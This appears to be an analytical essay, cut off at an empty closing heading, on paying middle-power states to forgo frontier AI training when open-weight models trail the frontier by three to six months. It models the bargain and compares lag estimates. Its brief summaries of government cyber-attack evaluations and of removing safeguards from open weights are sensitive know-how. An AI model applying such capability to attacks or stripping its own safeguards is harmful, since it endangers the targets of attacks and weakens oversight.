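# Paying states to forgo frontier AI training when open-weight models are close behind

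## The bargain and the puzzle it raises

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would have states give up training frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, in return for money, technology, or access to models built elsewhere. The usual precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible AI treaty, describes the nuclear treaty's central deal as one in which most of the world stays without nuclear weapons and gets nuclear power as compensation. Open-weight models complicate such a deal for AI. Their developers publish the weights, the parameters set by training, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best of them have been four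 months behind the frontier on average since January 2026. A state can therefore promise not to build frontier models and still use something close to them. This makes the promise easy to give, and it is less obvious why anyone should pay for it or send inspectors to check it.

### A state that can download what it does not train

A hypothetical state has a national AI programme, a few good research groups and 2,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor. A group of other states, the payer, asks it to promise to stop short of frontier training and offers something in return.

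Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights until it performs well on a huge body of data. The computation this takes is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic operations performed. Frontier training is training on the scale that produces the most capable models. Until now it has required enormous numbers of chips in one place and, as Uppsala University (2026) notes, more power than any single European site can provide. Sixteen H100s, used well, need about a week for 10²² FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. At that rate, the state's 2,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and 10²⁶ in about nineteen months, or rather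 longer in practice, since big clusters lose some efficiency to traffic between the chips. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, classes models above 10²⁶ FLOP as frontier models, so the state is not at the frontier today. With six times the chips, however, a 10²⁶ run would take a little over three months.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. The hypothetical state could run several dozen copies, each serving many users at once. A state without chips could not run the model even if it had the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on national dependence on foreign AI, advises governments to keep both lawfully obtained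 weights and the capacity to serve them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that openness comes in degrees. A developer may publish a model's weights but withhold the training data, training code and documentation. A state that downloads the weights can then train the model further to suit its own language or ministries, but it does not learn how to make the next model and has no claim on the next release.

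### Where forbidden training begins

An agreement needs a limit that both sides can recognise, and most proposals set it in training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The state with 2,000 chips would cross the lowest after about eight minutes of training and the highest after two months, so what it gives up by agreeing to "no frontier training" can vary greatly with the threshold chosen.

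The parties care about capabilities, and compute is a proxy for them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, whereas chips are expensive, specialised and countable. A fixed compute limit becomes less effective over time, because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes for the same reason that a compute cap on its own does not halt progress.

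Any estimate of the gap depends on what "frontier" means. It can refer to the most capable models at a given time or, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes, to any model above some level of danger, regardless of what other models exist. A gap in months makes sense only under the first definition, and even then its size depends on whether unreleased models count. Unless otherwise noted, "frontier" here means the most capable released models, so the gap is understated whenever a developer has a stronger model it hasn't released.

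A fixed compute limit can fall well below the frontier and even below open-weight models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times as much. A signatory could run that model but not train its equal. The draft allows this because nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and it bars modifying them only when the further training exceeds 10²³ FLOP. It also requires monitoring of every cluster with more memory than sixteen H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. One copy of Kimi K3 needs more than that even at half a byte per parameter, so a signatory could run it only under monitoring.

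### Loss, gain, payment and verification

Four quantities describe the exchange. The first is the capability loss of the forgoing state, the one that promises not to train frontier models. Let g be the gap, the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the frontier. The capability loss, L(g), is what the state loses in a year by using models g months old instead of frontier models. When the gap is zero, so is the loss. The reservation price, the least the state would accept for its promise, is not quite the same as this loss, because the state also saves the cost of training and may mind other effects of the promise. These include losing the skills that come with training and depending on foreign developers, which Chatham House regards as a possible problem for middle powers even when the models are open.

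The other side of the bargain is the payer's gain, B, the value to the payer of the state's restraint. The puzzle depends on how B varies with the gap, which has not yet been discussed.

The payment, P, could take several forms. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources for AI development, access to finished systems and financial proceeds, and they note that states could make such benefits conditional on common rules. Chips are attractive to the recipient, but it would also need them to break the agreement. Access to frontier models replaces what the state gives up, so when open models are close behind, access is worth little more than they are. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that countries content with "good enough" AI for most purposes may still want assured access to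 the frontier for a few demanding ones. It also suggests that the United States could offer that access in exchange for safety and security commitments, if others trusted the assurance.

The last quantity is the cost of verification, V: inspectors, records of where chips go, and some means of telling what the chips are doing. To keep matters simple, let the payer bear all of it, and let the capability loss stand for everything the state gives up. A bargain is then possible only if

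L(g) ≤ P ≤ B − V.

The payment has to cover what the state loses by forgoing frontier training, and it cannot exceed what the promise is worth to the payer minus the cost of checking that the state keeps it.

The left-hand side is a simple version of the participation condition, which requires that joining and complying leave the state better off than staying outside. A separate compliance condition requires that keeping the promise leave it better off than secretly breaking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat the two decisions separately in a small game-theoretic model of an AI treaty. They are right to do so, because money helps far more with participation than with compliance. A generous payment can persuade a state to join, but a payment that arrives whether or not the state cheats gives it no reason to comply.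 The payment deters cheating only to the extent that the payer can detect a breach and stop paying.

A breakout is a return to prohibited training, whether secret or just sudden. Verification is useful if it reveals a breakout within the response window, the time in which other parties can still respond effectively.

### The small-gap paradox

A small gap affects both sides of the bargain. If the forgoing state can download a model only a few months behind the frontier, L(g) is small, the state's reservation price is low, and a modest payment satisfies the participation condition. The temptation to cheat also seems to shrink, since a secret training run would advance the state's own use of AI by only those few months.

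The same facts seem to give the payer little reason to buy the promise. The state will have nearly frontier-level AI whatever it promises, so the promise appears to change little. Verification also seems hardly worthwhile if cheating brings so little, yet counting chips and monitoring what runs on them costs about the same whether the gap is two months or twenty. This puzzle could be called the "small-gap paradox", though that does not appear to be an established term. A small gap makes the promise easy to give and, for the same reason, seemingly not worth paying for or verifying. Clare and colleagues list a related objection to benefit sharing, that it may be redundant because AI spreads through markets anyway. They report that open models have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries.

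The argument for the paradox is persuasive, but it assumes that the payer's gain shrinks along with the state's loss. The definition of L(g) implies that the state loses little, but it doesn't imply that the payer gains little.

A little algebra shows how much rests on this. Suppose that the payer's gain is always some multiple k of the state's loss, so that B = k × L(g), with k greater than one. What the two sides can divide between them, after verification, is

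B − V − L(g) = (k − 1) × L(g) − V.

As the gap closes, L(g) goes to zero and the expression goes to −V. So however large k is, there is a gap below which the bargain wastes money, because the gain left to divide no longer covers the cost of checking. If the payer's gain also includes a part B₀ that does not depend on the gap, the expression goes to B₀ − V instead. If B₀ is larger than V, the bargain survives at any gap, since even when the state gives up very little by promising, the payer gains enough to cover the cost of checking.

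Whether such a B₀ exists depends on what the payer fears. If it fears what the forgoing state might do with capable AI, say in cyber operations, the assumption looks reasonable, because the state has the four-month-old model either way. The payer may instead fear the training itself, because one more project could produce a dangerous model by accident or make the leaders hurry. In that case, it is hard to see why the value of having one fewer project should depend only on the age of the best open-weight model. But this objection is not decisive, since someone else may soon publish what the forgoing state chose not to build, and the payer would then have bought only a short delay.

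Similar doubts apply to cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the chance of winning an AI race outright tempts parties to defect, and winning is worth far more than a year's use of slightly better models. But the parties in their model are major powers or blocs, and a state with 2,000 chips could not easily win such a race.

### Which states the puzzle concerns

Besides the gap between open and closed models, the gap between the leading state and the next one matters to an agreement. Finke means this second gap when he writes that the incentives of signatories "may depend sensitively on the gap", and he puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. The bargain is different for leading developers like these two, because their restraint would slow the frontier itself. The companies that publish the strongest open models are also largely in these two countries, so a promise from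 either would change g, which other states have to take as given. The payment might even go the other way, as Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to bring a reluctant leader into a treaty.

Some states have no near prospect of training frontier models because they lack chips, power, money or people. They would use other countries' models with or without an agreement, so they give up nothing by promising not to train their own. Paying them therefore has no additionality, meaning that it causes no restraint that would not have happened anyway. There may still be good reasons to share the benefits of AI with these states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions one, that everybody bears some of the risk from AI development and so should share in the benefits. That is an argument from fairness, and acting on it would not lead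 these states to show any additional restraint.

The puzzle mainly concerns states that do not train frontier models now but could plausibly start. Lists of "middle powers" match this group only roughly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but influence how others deploy and regulate the models. Its sample includes Kenya and Nigeria, which few would expect to reach the frontier soon. It also includes France and Canada, which are boundary cases because their companies Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, though with estimated compute below the 10²⁶ line.

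Sources disagree on how plausible it is that such a state would follow. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that a group of "bridge powers" pool their efforts to reach the frontier and then keep up with it. Reed, summarising the views of Anton Leicht, a writer on AI and middle powers, puts the cost of a joint frontier model at about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that these countries import frontier AI and keep some capability of their own below the frontier. The Tony Blair Institute adds that models which middle powers build from scratch quickly become obsolete. A government that finds this convincing will hold back without being paid, so paying it, like paying a state with no chips, would not change what it does. The hypothetical state is towards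 the weaker end of this middle group. It could cross a low treaty threshold within a week, but it would have to buy some ten thousand more chips to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in months rather than years.

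## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The small-gap paradox matters only if g is small, and published figures for 2026 range from a couple of weeks to eight months. Epoch AI's average of four months, mentioned at the start, comes from a single index and covers January to May. Much of the disagreement comes from which test analysts choose and which dates they use for the start and end of the gap.

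### Computing a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that reached an open model's score on some test, then count the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for the main open-weight releases since May 2024, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one score. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is awkward for comparisons across years because its tests change between versions.

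Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached on 1 September, so its lag was 64 days. On 3 December, with K3.1 Pro still the best open model, Raschka recalculated the lag as 93 days. The increase came entirely from the 29 days that had passed since the release.

The gap g on any date is the lag of the best open model on that date. It grows by a day each day until a stronger open model appears, so the launch-day figure is the smallest the gap gets before the next such release. If a new open leader came out every two months, always 64 days behind on arrival, the gap would average about 94 days. For a state that relies on downloads, this average is a better guide than the launch-day figure.

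The lag also depends on whether it is counted from the model's launch or from the release of its weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, eleven days before it released the weights, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Counting from the launch would shorten the lag to 53 days. But nobody could download the model then, so the later date is the right one for a state that wants to run the model itself.

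A time lag also doesn't measure how far the frontier has since advanced. When Raschka wrote, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. Some governments may not accept the best open model. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so a state unwilling to depend on Chinese models would face a gap of about six months instead of three.

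### Averages and fitted trends

Epoch AI measures the gap with its own composite measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

This procedure favors open models in two ways. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch re-estimates them many times from resampled results, and it treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch also measures the lag from the date a better model replaces the closed model at the frontier, while Raschka measures it from the closed model's release. If a closed model comes out on 1 January,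 a much better one replaces it at the frontier on 1 April, and an open model equals the first on 1 May, the lag is four months by Raschka's method and one month by Epoch's.

The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares that to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open models therefore look further behind in points than "four months" suggests, probably partly because of the lenient rule for ties.

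In its October 2025 edition, Epoch AI reported a gap of three months for the period since January 2023. The method note gives 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a score difference of 7 points, with a range of 0 to 14. For a while in 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. Epoch describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger. This is weak evidence of widening, because the older edition averaged over score levels while the newer one averages over days, and the newer estimate of four months is well inside the older interval.

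As of late November, Epoch AI still gave the January to May average. Mozilla's recurring report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a more recent snapshot of Epoch's index, which shows a five-point gap on 1 September.

Mozilla's own estimate compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Mozilla's fit to METR's data, closed models now complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. In the same fit, task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

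The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers comparing fitted trends because one unusual release affects the result less and the comparison shows how fast the gap is changing. He concedes that the answer depends on the regression model and that the method hides any break in the trend. Mozilla's two doubling times show the risk of extrapolating these trends. If both continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, a forecast that few people would accept based on what Mozilla itself calls a "simplified reproduction" of METR's work.

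Another reason for caution is that Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The four-month figure also assumes access to the models through hosted services. On Mozilla's hardware chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 points below. Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators for serving Kimi K3. The state with 2,000 chips has enough for that, but for a state with a few dozen, the practical gap is wider than any of the headline figures.

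### Government tests

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or finding a vulnerability. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets the V4-Pro result as placing the model between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to eight and a half months.

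AISI also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag.

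AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber seems to have narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, had put the lag in general capability at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. AISI considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which may have lowered their scores slightly. The ranges have no active defenders, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't show how well either would do against a well-protected company.

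CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI on cyber but is less favourable overall. CAISI combined results from software, science, mathematics and cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months.

### From months to capability

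A lag in months becomes a statement about capability only with some rate of progress. Let D be the time in which the length of task that models can complete doubles. A model g months behind then handles tasks shorter than the frontier's by a factor of

2^(g/D).

If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every four months, open models that trail by four months can complete tasks half as long. A six-month lag cuts the length to about a third, and an eight-month lag to a quarter. Mozilla's numbers are a lag of 4.4 months and a slower doubling time of 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When closed models manage twelve-hour tasks, open ones manage about seven hours. With a doubling time of four months, the same lag would mean a factor of 2.1.

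A constant lag therefore leaves open-weight models further behind in capability when progress is faster. The blogger thezvi seems to mean this when he writes in *On Kimi K3* that the lag is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". The absolute difference also grows as models improve. A model half as good as the best trailed by half an hour when the best could do one-hour tasks, but trails by six hours when the best can do twelve-hour tasks. That may be the difference between handing over a full day's work and having to check in halfway through.

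Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent (they are neither), one success in ten would correspond to about 93% reliability per step and seven in ten to about 99%. Two such models would look fairly similar on a test of individual steps, but the more reliable one would be far more useful to an attacker who needs the whole chain to work.

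Some capabilities also appear only once a model passes a threshold. In the same assessment, the institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most valuable result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none, although Raschka estimates that its general lag was only 95 days at release.

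A short lag does not always matter. According to Mozilla, either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours. Both can easily translate a form or summarise a report, so a four-month lag could be trivial for a ministry that mostly does such work but serious for one with longer tasks.

### Why the measures disagree

The estimated lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights date from April 2026, depends heavily on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), puts it at 2.2 months, using almost the same method as Raschka but on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The model is five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and eight months behind according to CAISI.

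How far an open-weight model trails depends on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first in human preference for website code, ahead of every closed model. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems.

K3.1 Pro is just as uneven. IT之家 reproduces a table of results, apparently Moonshot's own, in which the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.7% to 58.2% on a test of command-line work. It loses 38.1% to 68.1% on a scientific version of the same kind of test. It also ranks only thirteenth on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' sessions, although it is the best open model there. A composite index averages such results into one number, so the size of the lag it shows depends on how it weights each test.

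Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers optimise harder for the public ones, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in another language and pass hidden tests, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, which would imply a lag of two months or less. But CAISI found it clearly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because PortBench is also harder, and good models all score near the top of an easy test. Both explanations suggest that public scores understate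 the gap.

The lag is also meaningless if an analyst compares an open model's score on a new version of an index with a closed model's score on an old one, because the tests have changed. Using one version for all years avoids this, but old models score near zero on today's hard tests, so their order there is mostly noise. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark separates models well for a while and stops doing so once they have mastered it. This noise may partly explain the 9.8-month lag that yaroslavvb finds for DeepSeek V3, from December 2024. It also makes historical lags less reliable than recent ones, and weakens claims about the long-run trend.

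Rankings can mislead even without such problems. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap after Kimi K3's release at a couple of weeks. The model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very recent. That ranking doesn't mean Kimi K3 matches them, and Raschka puts its lag at about three months.

### Restricted and withheld capabilities

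These lags exclude models that only their developers have been able to test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch notes that they do not always release their best work, for safety or business reasons. For example, Epoch's data list an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 as unreleased, with no ECI score.

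If open models trail released frontier models by g months, and a laboratory keeps a model for m months before releasing it, open models trail what the laboratory has by g + m months. With the three-month gap Raschka measured in December and a two-month delay, the total would be five months. Outsiders rarely know m, and it can change without any visible sign. Moonshot also has its models before the public does, so the gap between laboratories could be smaller than g + m, but a state that depends on published weights doesn't benefit from Moonshot's early access.

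Developers of closed models can monitor users and block requests, so even a released model may have capabilities the public can't use. Developers can switch these protections off for trusted testers, and AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the system-level safeguards disabled. Their results therefore show more capability than the public can get from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development and simulated attacks, and anyone with a copy of the weights can remove most of the protections it has.

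The gap in cyber capability therefore depends on who would use the model. A person without special access is choosing between an open model that complies and a closed model that may refuse, so the open model could be the better tool despite its lower scores. For a government considering training its own model, the relevant comparison is with the closed model's unrestricted capability, because the government could leave safeguards off its own. By that measure, the gap in mid-2026 was large. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the V8 exploit benchmark, where Kimi K3 scored 32%. AISI had warned that same month that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would match the jump in cyber capability it saw in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

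More recent results suggest that open-weight models may be approaching the level American models reached in July. In the table reproduced by IT之家, K3.1 Pro scores 74.7% on that benchmark, close to the American average in July. By then the frontier had advanced further, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. If the scores are comparable, an open model would have taken less than four months to reach the level of the July leaders. They may not be, because government testers produced the July scores and Moonshot apparently produced the later ones. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro.

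### A range for late 2026

The following table lists the main estimates.

| Source | What it measures | Date of data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November and December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Mozilla | Fitted trends in METR task length | To September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, daily average | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
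| Epoch AI | ECI, average over score levels | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index v4.1, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Several domains combined, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Several domains combined, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 and 5 months |
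| AISI | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| thezvi | Personal judgement, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4 months, median guess 6 |

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that open-weight models trail the best public models by three to six months in general capability. The lower end is Raschka's December figure, the only one in the table that includes K3.1 Pro. The upper end reflects Epoch's stricter rule and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, which both make more allowance for the weaknesses of public benchmarks. The range excludes CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro because better open models have since replaced that model. Four months is a reasonable single estimate.

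The best independent estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, but it dates from July and may not hold for the most difficult attacks. No comparable estimate exists for models that laboratories have not released. Open-weight models trail those by at least as much as they trail public models, so an agreement that relied on the public figure would have to allow for a possibly larger gap.

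## What a state loses by giving up frontier training

A state that gives up frontier training can still rely on open-weight models, which are currently three to six months behind the frontier, so it may lose little capability. Its reservation price, the smallest payment it would accept to forgo training, also depends on how much money it saves by not training and on whatever it valued about training besides the finished model.

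### The terms of the reservation price

Let R be the reservation price. Then

R = L(g) − T + X.

L(g) is the capability loss, T is what the state would have spent on training in a year, and X covers everything else it gives up: the option to train later, the skills people gain by training models, prestige, security uses for which it wants its own model, and independence from foreign suppliers. T is subtracted because the state keeps that money. If T is larger than L(g) and X together, R is negative, and the state would forgo frontier training even without payment. A payment therefore changes the state's decision only where R is positive.

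A simple formula shows how the price depends on the gap. Its numbers are an illustration made for this text and not an estimate for any country. Let V now stand for the yearly value of frontier AI to the state, instead of the cost of verification, and let r be the monthly growth in that value as models improve. A model g months old is worth V e^(−rg) a year, so the loss is

L(g) = V(1 − e^(−rg)).

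With V = 20 units of money and r = 0.05, the state loses 3.6 units a year if the gap is 4 months and 9.0 if it is 12 months. The first month of the gap costs about one unit a year, and each further month costs slightly less than the one before.

A growth rate of 5% a month means that the value of frontier AI doubles about every fourteen months. By some estimates, the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If value grew that fast, r would be 0.17 and a four-month gap would mean a loss of 10 units instead of 3.6. The lower rate suits a government if either kind of model can do most of its work, but is less suitable for one that wants to automate research. A smooth curve also can't represent a capability that appears all at once, such as the browser exploits that Kimi K3 failed to produce.

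The formula also holds only if the state would have reached the frontier. If its own model would have trailed by h months, the state loses only V(e^(−rh) − e^(−rg)) in capability by promising not to train, which is 0.8 units when h is 3 and g is 4. If h is larger than g, the state gets a better model by downloading one and loses no capability. The hypothetical state with 2,000 chips is probably in that position, so its price depends almost entirely on X and T.

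In the simplest case X and T cancel, and the reservation price equals the capability loss. The table shows what happens when they don't.

| X − T | R with no gap | R at 4 months | R at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.0 | −0.4 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| +4 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |

When training costs 4 units more than the other benefits are worth, the state needs no payment until the gap passes about four and a half months. This threshold is in the middle of the current range of estimates for the gap, so a disagreement over a month or two could determine whether the payment changes what the state does. When the other benefits exceed the cost by 4 units, the state wants at least 4 units even if open-weight models have caught up completely. A small gap therefore makes the promise cheap only for states that value AI mainly for what it can do.

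### What the state saves

According to Epoch AI's cost modelling, which *Sovereign by necessity?* cites, the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On this trend, a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The article puts individual training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027, though these figures rest partly on a consultancy's estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected much higher costs. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), he said in April 2024 that frontier training then cost about $100 million and was heading for $5 to 10 billion per run by 2025 or 2026.

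*The End of the Foundation Model Era* also cites a reported training cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that frontier-level reasoning no longer requires large sums. This is a poor guide to what a state would save, because a figure of this kind covers the computation for a final run but leaves out chip purchases, staff and failed experiments, all of which a new national programme would have to pay for.

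Matching an old model gets cheaper over time. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, reproducing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026, but by then the model is three years old. A state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying, which may be why Leicht's estimate for a joint effort by middle powers, $500 billion over four years, is far above the cost of any single training run.

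A small gap also shortens the useful life of each model. Suppose the state trains one frontier model and then stops, while open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier. The state's model starts four months ahead of the open models, and they catch up four months later. In the illustration, that lead is worth 0.6 units. With a twelve-month gap, the lead would last a year and be worth 4.1 units, about seven times as much, because a wider gap makes the lead larger as well as longer. A single frontier training run is therefore hard to justify by its results when open models are close behind, and a government that still wants one probably has other reasons.

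### What national programmes reveal

Those other reasons make up X, and nobody has a good way of pricing them. The best available evidence of their value is that governments and public bodies pay for models that are not at the frontier. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. It also cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

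*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that a usable national model would cost $8 million to $14 million to train on H100 chips, or $19 million to $32 million on the older A100s. It argues that such a model could support important public applications and build local skills even if it didn't match the best systems. A government that spends $10 million on a model no better than a free download must value the skills, language coverage or independence at $10 million or more, unless it has misjudged the free alternative.

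This spending shows that X exists, but whether an agreement would take it away depends on the training threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token (a fragment of a word). A national model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five weeks on 2,000 H100s. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow this model, but the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid it. Under that limit, the state would give up its language model as well as a distant ambition to reach the frontier.

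Many states could get much of what they want by adapting other people's models. *Thomson* (2026) describes a family of models made this way and argues that sovereignty now depends more on the skill to change a model than on the money to train one from scratch. In the past, a model adapted to improve in one domain tended to lose skills in others. The developers tried to limit these losses at every stage of training and report that the process worked repeatedly on several base models with modest budgets. They are describing their own product, but the finding is plausible, and it lowers X for any state that can do the same.

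The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop further training of an existing model after about thirteen hours on 2,000 H100s. It would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, because better algorithms could keep raising capabilities without larger runs. Inspectors would check that medium-scale training uses only approved methods. Scher and colleagues intend the research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but a state with a few good research groups might still mind these rules more than the compute limit, since they affect what its scientists can work on.

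### What a public model replaces

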